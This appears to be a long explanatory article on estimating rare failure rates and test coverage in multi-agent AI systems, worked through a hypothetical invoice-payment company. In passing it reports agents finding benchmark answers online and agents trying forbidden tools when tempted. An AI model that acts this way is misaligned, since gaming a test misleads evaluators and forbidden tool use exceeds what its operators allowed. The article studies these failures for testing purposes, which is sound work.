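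The researchers set the models' random sampling to zero where the models allowed it, so outcomes may vary more in ordinary use. Over the 24 months of model releases they covered, accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability score improved only slightly. The preprint scored every task with mixed outcomes as zero, an error corrected in the final version. Newer models have since appeared, and two collections of tasks can't represent all uses of agents. Even a perfect result over five runs would prove little about a single task, since the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be 45%.

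A test is also only as reliable as its method for judging success. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They also found that agents could look up the answers to some of the general tasks online, so a pass did not always show that the agent had solved the task.

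If the oracle misses a share *m* of failures, a clean run limits only the failures that it would have noticed. The bound becomes roughly

3 / (*n*(1 − *m*)).

Suppose the company saves the auditor's time by counting every test without an alarm as a success. If the rules miss 20% of failures, the bound after 3,000 tests rises from 0.10% to about 0.125%. If they miss 90%, as with corrected invoices, it rises to about 1%. If the rules always miss a certain kind of failure, tests without an alarm give no evidence of how rare it is, however many the company runs.

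### When use or the system changes

The weighted sum also depends on the shares, which the company has to estimate from its records. Ten mixed documents in one month are compatible with a long-run average of about five to 18 a month. At 18 a month, the bound after 3,000 routine tests would be 28 failures instead of 20.

The shares can also change. If a large supplier starts sending mixed documents and their number rises from ten to 100 a month, the bound rises from 20 to 110, even though the agents haven't changed. With 30 clean tests of mixed documents, the bound would rise only from 11 to 19. Testing a rare kind of document therefore also limits how much the bound rises if that kind becomes more common.

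Rabanser and colleagues raise a more basic objection: agents have no fixed operational profile, because they may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing them. There is also no agreed definition of failure, for example when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route. On this view, nobody knows enough to justify a single failure probability. The objection is strong for a general assistant with internet access but weaker for the payment company, which can count its documents and define a wrong payment. Even there, the figures hold only while the work stays much the same.

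Tests of an old version of a system are weaker evidence about a new one. Even rewording the instructions can matter. When Rabanser and colleagues did this without changing the meaning, the models lost between 4% and 24% of their original accuracy. Providers can also change a model without changing its name, and Tunctürk and colleagues disclose that they did not use a fixed, dated version of two of their three models.

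A failure-free result also proves less when a team has made repeated attempts to get one. If every version of a system has a failure probability of 0.1%, each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the team makes small, useless changes and runs 3,000 fresh tests on each of 20 versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. The team may sincerely believe that the last change solved the problem. To avoid this, it can choose the final version before testing it on new invoices. It should also report the earlier attempts with the result.

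### Can earlier evidence replace some of the tests?

The bounds so far do not account for what the company knew before testing. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely each value of *θ* seemed before the tests. The test results then update the prior.

If the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 3,000 clean tests again give a bound of about 0.1%, and the company may now say that *θ* is below it with 95% probability. The same prior gives the chance that another *n* tasks will succeed after *n* clean tests:

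(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1).

This probability is close to one half for any large *n*. If 3,000 tests pass without a failure and there is no other evidence, the next 3,000 payments are about as likely to include a failure as not.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new tests needed. If the company had already run 2,000 clean tests on the previous version and counted them in full, it would need about 1,000 more to reach 0.1%. If it counted them at half their value because the model had changed, it would need about 2,000 more. The company would have to choose the discount by judging how similar the two versions are, because the old tests don't measure that similarity.

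Evidence about the design can reduce the number of tests needed by far more. Suppose a rule in ordinary program code calculates the credit on a mixed document, and the testers think it either works every time or has a fault that could affect any share of these documents, with all shares equally likely. If they are 90% sure beforehand that it has no fault, two clean tests reduce the probability of a fault to below 5%. If they are only 50% sure, they need 19. Someone who has inspected the code may have good reasons for the higher figure. That figure is much harder to justify for a language model, because nobody can tell from its code how it will behave on a new kind of document.

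When tests find no failures, the prior can also determine most of the result. In the hazard-statement experiment, none of the three models failed on substances with a single statement, in 18 to 20 runs each. Yet the estimated ranges for their failure probabilities extended up to 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%, with higher upper ends for the models that failed more on the other substances. Tunctürk and colleagues used a method that lets evidence about one kind of case influence the estimate for another, so these differences did not come from the single-statement tests.

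Such borrowing is reasonable if the kinds are similar, but for an untested edge case that similarity is often in doubt. If the company's prior treats mixed documents as much like routine invoices, 3,000 routine tests can lower the estimate for both. If the reader agent ignores credits, the estimate for mixed documents is wrong, and more routine tests won't reveal the error. Estimating failure probabilities beyond the tested cases requires a similar assumption about how tested and untested cases are related. The company can check its own assumption more directly by running some mixed documents.

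## Can the probability of a rare failure be estimated from a small test?

A test that records only success or failure discards information about how likely each task was to fail. In 3,000 payments without an error, the reader agent's chance of a misreading may have been negligible for every invoice, or it may have been 5% for a few. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% either way. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) warns that precisely estimating failure probabilities near 1 in 100,000 takes a prohibitive number of runs.

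Testers need fewer runs if they measure how likely each input is to cause a failure and extrapolate from those most likely to do so. They can also make failures more common during the test and correct the estimate for this afterwards. Both methods assume that the test inputs resemble real ones, and both need a reliable way to recognise failures.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Jones and colleagues start from an input's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model shows a certain behaviour when given that input. For the payment company, the input would be an invoice and the behaviour a wrong payment. They convert *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

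*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

The score is −1.93 for a probability of 0.1%, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. It has no upper limit, so extrapolating it in a straight line never produces a probability above 100%.

Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of inputs with a score above *ψ*. For the worst inputs, Jones and colleagues assume that

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative, and they fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a nearly straight line. Jones and colleagues have some reasons to expect this pattern in language models, but they leave testing it against the other two to later work.

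To forecast the worst of *n* inputs, they look for the score *ψₙ* that only one input in *n* exceeds. At that score, *S* is 1/*n*, so

−log *n* = *aψₙ* + *b*, which gives *ψₙ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Converting the score back gives the probability, *pₙ* = exp(−exp(−*ψₙ*)).

Suppose the 1% of inputs most likely to fail each do so at least 1 time in 1,000, and the top 0.1% at least 1 time in 100. Along the line through these two points, −log *p*, where *p* is the failure probability, shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

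| Number of inputs | −log *p* | Failure probability of the worst input | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

The formula printed in the paper has log *n* − *b*, but the derivation gives log *n* + *b*. With these figures, the printed formula would put the worst of 100,000 inputs at 99%.

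The forecast describes a typical batch, and in about 37% of batches of 100,000 inputs, no input would reach 13%. The total number of failures can still be substantial even if no single input fails often. If the same line held for all inputs, running 1,000 of them once each would have a 7% chance of showing any failure, but running 100,000 would produce about seven failures.

Testers can make this kind of forecast even if a test input rarely fails. The input doesn't have to fail at all during the test if they can calculate its probability of failure directly. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimates that don't depend on finding failing inputs, because there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

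### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Larger tests helped, and forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

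Jones and colleagues compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The baseline underestimated the true probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. A company that relies on an underestimate could release a system too early. Even the 34% rate is far above the 5% that a 95% upper bound would allow, and they give no margin of error with their forecasts.

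In the experiment closest to ordinary use, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different sets of instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant. They forecast how likely the model was to choose a harmful action in a multiple-choice question under the worst set. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Answers to such questions may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

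Small errors in the test can change a forecast a lot. In the worked example, if the top 0.1% of inputs failed at least 2% of the time instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would rise from 13% to 29%. Over 500 runs of one input, a 2% failure rate would produce about ten failures and a 1% rate about five, a difference that could easily be chance.

Even a test with few inputs can require many runs to measure each input's score. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed answer, which takes a single pass through the model. A payment can go wrong in many ways, so the company would have to run the whole system repeatedly on each invoice. With 100 runs, an invoice that fails 0.1% of the time would show no failure about 90% of the time, and its estimated score would then be minus infinity. When Jones and colleagues measured probabilities by repeated sampling, they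 drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or 500 to each where too few questions had produced a harmful answer. They suggest reducing the number of runs by stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the ten worst.

More runs do not help if the test inputs leave out an important kind of case. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that this forecasting method tends to overestimate the probability of failure, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it when the test misses a rare group of inputs that fail often. The company's mixed documents, which make up 0.1% of payments, are such a group if the reader agent always ignores credits. A random test of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of including no mixed documents. The ten highest scores would then all come from routine invoices, and a line through them would not reflect how the agent handles credits.

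### Sampling from a version that fails more often

Importance sampling makes rare failures common enough to count. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an altered version of a model that fails more often, then reduce the weight of each failure to correct for this. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model produces output *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the altered one does, the estimate from *k* outputs is

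(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*),

where *h* is 1 if the judge finds a failure and 0 otherwise. On average, this gives the original model's failure probability as the judge would measure it, provided that the altered version can produce every failure the original can.

Suppose again that the reader agent misplaces the decimal point on one clear invoice in 10,000. In 500 ordinary runs, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing no error. An altered version that makes the same error in one run out of ten would produce about 50 errors in 500 runs. Each error is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version as in the original, so each counts as 0.001 of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the original agent is therefore 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.

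Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used an earlier form of this approach to estimate how often random inputs would make one particular word or word fragment the model's most likely next output. Wu and Hilton altered the choice of inputs, whereas Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and alter the model.

Angell and colleagues first showed why a single answer per question is not enough. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests had at least one harmful answer. A request counted toward the 74% even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful.

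It also depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because with another model, Olmo-3-7B, it found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests. But false alarms this rare would barely affect an ordinary test, so the judge's usual accuracy score wouldn't reveal them.

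Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than plain sampling to produce matching results. For example, it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because the reference values came from plain sampling of only 10,000 outputs. One failure in 10,000 outputs is compatible with a true probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

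Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one invoice would therefore be of little use for predicting failure on a similar invoice with different wording. The researchers also used estimates for 30% of these rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split usually puts versions of the same request in both groups.

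### When the altered model fails differently

Importance sampling works badly if the altered version rarely makes some of the original model's errors. Suppose the reader agent makes only two kinds of error, misplacing a decimal point and reading a subtotal as the total, each with a probability of 0.005%. The altered version misplaces the decimal point in 10% of runs but reads a subtotal as the total in only 0.001%. A decimal-point error then has a weight of 0.0005, and a subtotal error has a weight of 5.

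In 199 out of 200 tests of 500 runs each, no subtotal error would appear, and the estimate would be about 0.005%, half the true value. In the remaining test, a single subtotal error would raise the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a company that runs one test will almost certainly get the low figure. Repeating the test a few times would probably give the same low figure and make that figure look more reliable than it is.

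The discussion of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar example for a related method. If the altered model becomes more likely to use one insult but not another, extrapolating from the altered model can badly underestimate how often the original model insults people.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to limit this problem by penalising alterations that move the model too far from the original. They tested failures as rare as one in a billion, though most of these "failures" were the appearance of a particular word in a text of up to 50 word fragments. They calculated the true probability of such an event from the model's own probabilities, which gave them a much better reference than counting. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method needed on average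 over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, including the computing used to prepare the altered model.

The advantage shrank to at most 35 times when the event required three words in a fixed order. It was at most 11 times when the words could appear in any order, because the altered model had to cover more ways for the event to happen. For the most common of these events, plain sampling was far more efficient. Wrong payments can happen in many more ways, and nobody can calculate their true probability to check the estimate. Yang and colleagues warn that weights that look stable do not prove that the altered model covers every important kind of failure.

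### Splitting a long run into stages

Splitting methods use the original model, but devote more of the test to runs already heading toward a failure. Suppose the bank times out on 1% of payments. In 10% of those cases, the second paying agent takes over the invoice while the first request is still on its way. In 10% of these, both requests go through and the company pays twice. Double payments then occur in 0.01% of cases, so 3,000 complete runs would contain 0.3 of them on average.

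With splitting, testers start 1,000 runs, of which about 10 reach a timeout. They save the state of these 10 runs and continue each one 100 times. About 100 of the 1,000 continuations reach the second agent, and testers continue each of those 100 runs 10 times. About 100 of the resulting 1,000 runs end in a double payment. The estimated probability of a double payment is the product of the three shares, 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%.

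The 100 double payments are not independent evidence, because they all come from about ten timeouts. Chance alone could easily have produced seven or 13 timeouts instead, which would change the estimate by 30%. Testers must also be able to copy the whole system at each stage, including the agents' messages, the payment queue and a simulated bank. The calculation also leaves out double payments with other causes, such as a supplier sending the invoice twice.

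*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids leaving out other routes to failure. The method pauses the model several times while it writes, sorts the partial texts into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Each text has a weight, and the total weight of a group stays the same when its texts are copied or dropped. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of the failures. It is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes individual estimates less reliable.

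The number of samples the method needed depended heavily on the grouping. In one test, a small model wrote children's stories, and about one in 80,000 was toxic. The best grouping used the model's internal state early in the story and a toxicity score later, and needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling, apparently because the beginning of a story contained few signs of how it would end. Random groups needed more than five times as many. Even with the best grouping and over 14,000 samples per estimate, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than their average.

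It is also hard to tell how close an agent's run is to failure, since a payment that will go wrong can look normal until the bank times out. *SCARCE* (2026) applies splitting to multi-turn conversations and learns a measure of progress towards failure from data, because no natural one exists.

Splitting also lets testers reuse their samples more accurately if they discover that their definition of failure was too narrow. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the samples. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original kind of failure underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because they had produced too few of the newly included stories. Splitting had an error of between 1% and 14%. A company that later decides to count late payments as failures could re-examine its saved runs in the same way, if the oracle can recognise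 late payments in them.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to the choice of prompts, which works for models that testers can use but not inspect. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's internal weights, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually does not have.

### Estimating failures that the monitor misses

The most important event for the company is a wrong payment that no rule flags. To estimate its probability, testers run the agents with the rules active and set *h* to 1 only if the payment is wrong and no rule flags it.

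The weights also affect the miss rate. Suppose 500 runs with an altered reader agent produce 50 wrong payments. Forty have a misplaced decimal point and a weight of 0.0005 each, and the rules catch them all. The other ten go to a supplier with a similar name and have a weight of 0.005 each, and the rules miss them all. Simple counting gives a miss rate of 10 in 50, or 20%. With the weights, it is 0.05/0.07, or 71%, because the original agent pays the wrong supplier more often than it misplaces a decimal point. The estimated probability of an uncaught wrong payment is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000.

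The oracle has to be independent of the monitor, because any failure that both miss would be left out of the estimate. False alarms by the oracle inflate the estimate. If it wrongly flagged one correct payment in 10,000, it would roughly double an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

Importance sampling can make a better oracle practical by reducing the number of runs to check. At five minutes per payment, the auditor can check all 500 runs in about 42 hours. Plain sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many runs, which would take 420 to 830 hours to check. It is uncertain whether the reduction would be as large for a payment system, because these studies measured single models that produced text. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which also requires simulating the user's responses, but they did not test it. Yang and colleagues present agents as the reason for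 their work, but their experiments used short texts from two small models.

Long runs make importance sampling harder because the weights of all steps multiply. If the original model is 10% more likely than the altered one to choose the action taken at each of 100 steps, the run has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. One such run could dominate the estimate. The company can reduce this problem by altering only the reader agent, since steps by unaltered agents do not change the weight. But then the test would mainly produce failures that begin with a misread invoice, and rarely those that begin with a slow bank.

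To study failures that happen when a bank is slow, testers can simulate a slow bank more often instead of changing the model. Suppose the bank is slow for 1% of real payments, and the testers make it slow in 250 of 500 simulated ones. To correct for the difference, they give each payment with a slow bank a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and every other payment a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If 25 of the payments with a slow bank result in an uncaught double payment and no other payment goes wrong, the estimated probability is 25 × 0.02/500, or 0.1%. Testers don't need access to the model's internals, but they do need to know how often the bank is slow. If it is slow for 5% of real payments instead of 1%, the probability of an uncaught double payment is five times as high.

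## How can testers tell what remains untested?

Testers can look for untested cases systematically if they list everything the tests could exercise. Coverage is the share of that list that the tests did exercise. If the payment company lists 20 items and its tests exercise 11, coverage is 55%, and testers can turn to the other nine next.

A test coverage figure depends on the list of items to test as much as on the tests themselves. A company that lists only its agents reaches 100% as soon as each agent has run once.

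### Agents, tools and hand-overs

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, derive the list of what to test from the program code that sets up a multi-agent system. The list contains every agent that a task can reach, every tool an agent may use, every tool an agent must not use, and every hand-over from one agent to another. A permitted tool counts as covered when the record of a test shows the agent using it. For a banned tool, the record has to show the ban taking effect, for example through a refusal or a blocked attempt. The absence of a call is not enough, because the agent may never have had a reason to use the tool.

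Suppose the company's four agents have three tools, for reading documents, looking up orders and sending money. Each agent may use only the tool for its own job, so eight pairings of agent and tool are forbidden. The matching agent can pass an invoice to either paying agent or return it to the reader agent for a second reading. The testers run a few hundred ordinary invoices.

| Items on the list | Number | Exercised by ordinary invoices |
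|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 4 |
| Permitted links between agent and tool | 4 | 4 |
| Forbidden links between agent and tool | 8 | 0 |
| Hand-overs between agents | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 11 |

Nobody has tested what happens when an agent tries to use a forbidden tool or when the matching agent returns an invoice. Testers could not have found these gaps from the success rate, because every payment in the test may have been correct.

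The list also has gaps. On the morning when the bank was slow, the invoice went from one paying agent to the other through a queue. This hand-over isn't among the four on the list because it wasn't direct. Kahani and Bagherzadeh met a similar problem in systems that switched between agents in ordinary program code, and had to add those hand-overs to the list. Even if the list included the queue, tests could reach full coverage without having both paying agents work on the same invoice at once.

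They tried the method on ten systems, with 49 agents in total, built with a toolkit from OpenAI. The lists contained 403 items. For each tool link and hand-over, a language model wrote a user request meant to trigger it. The system ran the request with simulated tools, and the model could revise it up to four times after seeing the result. The tests exercised 45 of 65 permitted tool links (69%) and 31 of 41 hand-overs (76%). The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, which don't match its tables.

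Some hand-overs were hard to provoke. In one system, an assistant should have passed users to a Spanish-speaking agent if they preferred Spanish, but it answered the first three requests itself. It handed over only after the fourth, which suggested connecting the user to someone else. Other misses came from mistakes in the list of items to cover. One system accounted for 11 of the 20 missed tool links, and many of these were items that its code presented as tools but the test software could not call. An uncovered item can therefore mean either that the test was weak or that the list was wrong.

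For the 248 forbidden links, the requests tempted an agent to use a tool it was not allowed to use. The agent tried to use it in 23 cases (9%), across six of the ten systems. In the other 225, it did not try within five requests, either because the restriction works or because the requests were not tempting enough. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test series once, with one older model, GPT-4.1 mini, so other models may give quite different rates.

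### What developers leave untested

Much of an agent system is ordinary code that passes on the model's output, carries out its actions and decides what happens next. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined this code in ten popular open-source projects, five of them multi-agent systems. They traced which lines depend on a model's output and measured what share of these lines the projects' own automated tests ran. The share averaged 44% and ranged from 5% for the research agent RD-Agent to 93% for the programming agent Kimi Code.

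They then randomly sampled 700 conditions from this code. A condition is a point where the program chooses between paths, such as "if the bank has not answered, put the invoice back in the queue". Tests cover a condition fully if they produce every outcome and partly if they produce only some. If the simulated bank always answers promptly, the tests cover this condition only partly.

| What the condition controls | Conditions | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
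|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of the agents' work | 98 | 14 | 22 | 62 |
| Handling of tool actions | 165 | 63 | 38 | 64 |
| All purposes | 700 | 179 | 172 | 349 |

Orchestration had the lowest share of fully covered conditions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool actions are easier to test because they have a fixed format, while orchestration depends on what has already happened in a run. Conditions for recovering from errors did little better, with 9 of 51 fully covered. The company's duplicate payment arose in error-recovery code, when the system put an invoice back in the queue after a timeout.

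The study counts only the automated tests that come with each project, so developers may have tried some of these conditions in other ways.

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which has a language model write tests for uncovered code. A simulated model reply often has to pass through several parts of the program before it reaches the condition under test, and each part requires data in a certain form. HarnessTester therefore lets the test-writing model look up those forms. After two hours per project, 22 of the 98 orchestration conditions had gone from uncovered to fully covered and five from partly to fully covered, which raised the number fully covered from 14 to 41. The other 57 still had at least one outcome that no test had produced.

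The new tests also found 122 real faults in recent versions of the projects. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. One fault was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent was supposed to remove secrets such as passwords from its saved history, but it missed any in a list inside another list.

### Covered code can still be wrong

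A test can run code without checking that it works. Xiong and colleagues measured how often this happens by planting small faults in the code that depends on the model and rerunning the projects' tests. On average, the tests detected 34% of the faults. Another 38% were in code that no test ran, and 26% were in code that the tests ran without failing. The tests therefore missed roughly four in ten of the faults in code they ran.

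HarnessTester also missed most of the faults when Xiong and colleagues tested it on 250 that developers had already fixed. They told it which part of the program contained each fault, but not what was wrong. It exposed 43 (17%), while the best competing tools exposed two.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that full coverage of their list does not guarantee correct behaviour. In one of their own tests, for example, a tool returned garbled data, and the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible answer. The test still passed because it checked only that the agent had called the tool, had not crashed and had replied without showing the raw error.

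Coverage is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for proving that a system works. If no test has exercised a hand-over, the company has no test evidence about it, but even when a test has, the value of the evidence depends on the oracle.

### Testing every pair

An edge case can also be an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, which a list of single items does not include. In combinatorial testing, testers list the factors that might matter and the values each can take. They then choose a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or any three or more.

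Suppose the company names ten factors, such as the type of document, the currency, the amount and the speed of the bank's reply, and gives each four values. There are then 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. But ten factors form only 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, or 720 in all. Each test covers 45 of these, one for each pair, so the company needs at least 720/45 = 16 tests. Colbourn gives the general minimum as *vᵗ* tests for covering every combination of values among any *t* factors with *v* values each.

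Sixteen tests are enough for five such factors. Ten factors need more, and 28 tests are enough. The company starts with the 16 tests for five factors, matches each of the other five factors with one of the first five, and gives both the same value in every test. This covers every pair of values except those in which two matched factors have different values. Twelve more tests cover these, each with one value for all of the first five factors and a different value for all of the others.

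A set of tests that covers every pair of values may not be the smallest possible, and NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the minimum size is generally unknown. As the number of factors grows, covering every pair takes a smaller share of the possible combinations. For 20 factors with five values each, the reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing* gives a set of 45 tests that covers every pair, out of about 95 trillion combinations.

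Tests that cover every pair of values can miss a fault that depends on three factors. The company pays an invoice twice if the bank is slow, the other paying agent makes the second attempt, and the amount is within the €15,000 limit. A set that covers every pair includes a test with a slow bank and a second attempt by the other agent, but the amount in that test might be €18,000. The gate would then block the payment and hide the fault. A set that covers every combination of three values must include the failing one, but it needs at least 4³ = 64 tests.

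### Do failures involve only a few factors?

Combinatorial testing works well if failures depend on few factors, and in conventional software most do. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) summarise NIST studies from 1999 to 2004, in which one or two factors caused most failures and progressively fewer involved three or more. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that this research found covering every pair of factors would detect over 70% of faults and covering every three about 90%. A similar study found that covering every six would detect nearly all.

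NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six factors. An earlier NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data from six studies "certainly not conclusive". To cover every combination of six factors with four values each, the company would also need at least 4,096 tests, which would take an auditor about 340 hours to check at five minutes each.

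Edge cases may involve more factors than these averages suggest. According to tutorial slides from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, testing and use first remove the easy faults, which involve one or two factors. The faults left in a mature system are therefore likely to involve more.

The same slides include data that may explain why so few factors matter. In 7,685 expressions from aircraft software, the number of conditions that a program checked at one branch had a similar distribution to the number of factors involved in failures. If this is the explanation, the pattern should also hold for the ordinary code around agents, including the company's gate and payment queue. But a language model does not choose its output through branches that a programmer wrote. Every word of an invoice can affect the result, so there is no obvious reason for the limit to be six factors.

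The closest evidence comes from image and text classifiers. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) distorted inputs, for example by making pictures brighter and blurrier, and used a model's accuracy under one or two distortions to predict its accuracy under three or four. They report an overall error of less than 7%, although it reached almost 11 percentage points for combinations of three strong distortions. Average accuracy therefore seems to depend largely on effects that show up with one or two distortions. But these errors are far too large for predicting rare failures, because the company needs to distinguish a failure probability of 0.1% from one of 1%.

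One test per combination is also not enough, because a language model may fail in only some runs. If the reader agent fails in 5% of runs with a certain combination, the company would have to run each of its 28 tests 59 times (1,652 runs in all) to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A list of factors includes only what someone thought of, but records of past runs can show how much is missing. Suppose the company sorts 5,000 logged runs into kinds and finds 40 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next run is of a new kind at

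40 / 5,000 = 0.8%.

To see why, we can pick one of the 5,000 runs at random and treat it as the last. It would be the first of its kind only if none of the other 4,999 runs was of the same kind. This is true of exactly 40 runs, so the chance is 40 in 5,000. The chance that the next run will be of a new kind is almost the same.

At 10,000 payments a month, about 80 would be of kinds not in the log. This figure is uncertain because it is based on only 40 runs. If another 20 kinds occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 45 to 115 payments.

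The company can use this estimate to add the missing kinds to its weighted sum of failure probabilities. If it knows nothing about how the agents handle new kinds, it cannot exclude 80 failures a month from them alone. But the 40 runs show how the agents handled kinds they met only once, and an auditor could check all 40 in under three and a half hours. If every payment was right, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability for new kinds would be roughly 7%, which would reduce the 80 possible failures to about six.

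The estimate assumes that runs are independent and that future runs come from the same operational profile as the log. If a supplier sends 30 copies of one strange document in a single morning, those runs are not independent, and the document looks like a common kind. If the company starts buying from a new country, the operational profile changes, and new kinds may arrive much more often than 0.8% of the time. The log must also record real use, because testers choose the mix of cases in made-up tests.

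The result depends even more on how the company defines a kind. The same 5,000 runs might give these figures:

| What defines a kind | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 0 | 0% |
| Type of document, currency and speed of the bank's reply | 40 | 0.8% |
| The same, plus the supplier | 600 | 12% |
| Every detail of the invoice | 5,000 | 100% |

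All of these figures are correct, but the first and last are useless. The company will never notice that mixed documents are new if it counts them as invoices. If it counts every invoice as its own kind, tests on one are no evidence about the next. The right level of detail depends on which differences affect the agents, and the company may not know that until something fails.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses a related formula from ecology to estimate how many different sequences of actions and tools an agent might follow. If the tests show *d* sequences, of which *f*₁ appear once and *f*₂ appear twice, the estimated total is

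*d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If testers have seen 200 different sequences, 40 of them once and 20 twice, the estimated total is 240 and coverage is 200/240, or 83.3%. The true total may be much higher, because the tests could miss any number of extremely rare sequences. Coverage can also fall when testers find a new sequence. If the next run shows one, the estimated total rises to 243 and coverage drops to 82.7%.

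### Combining several measures in one score

AgentAssay combines this measure with four others. They cover the tools that the tests used, the extreme values they tried for each tool's settings, the language models they ran, and the variety of situations they reached. The overall score is the geometric mean,

*C* = (*C*₁ × *C*₂ × *C*₃ × *C*₄ × *C*₅)^(1/5),

so it is zero if any of the five is zero. A system with 90% on four measures and nothing on the fifth would get 72% from an ordinary average, but it gets zero here.

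This rule only loosely resembles the claim that a system is only as trustworthy as its least-tested edge case. If the fifth measure rises from zero to just 1%, the overall score jumps to 37%. The rule also applies only to whole measures. If the tests use nine of an agent's ten tools, tool coverage is 90%, even if the untested tool is the one that sends money.

None of the five measures accounts for when the tests ran, so a test from before the last change of model counts as much as one from yesterday. Few researchers have studied how long evidence about agents stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on the validation of agents and related systems, assigning 105 to behaviour and only 14 to validity over time, which includes changes in a system's memory, software and working environment. A single reviewer selected the papers and the review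 did not judge their quality, so the count shows how little work exists on the subject but not how good it is. The company can record the date and system version of each test, and mark an item as untested again whenever a new model, instruction or tool might affect it.

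## Which tests bring out failures that nobody foresaw?

To find a failure that nobody foresaw, testers have to create situations that no one wrote down in advance and then notice that something went wrong. Noticing is often harder, because a program can generate far more unusual invoices than the payment company's auditor can check.

### Checking results without knowing the right answer

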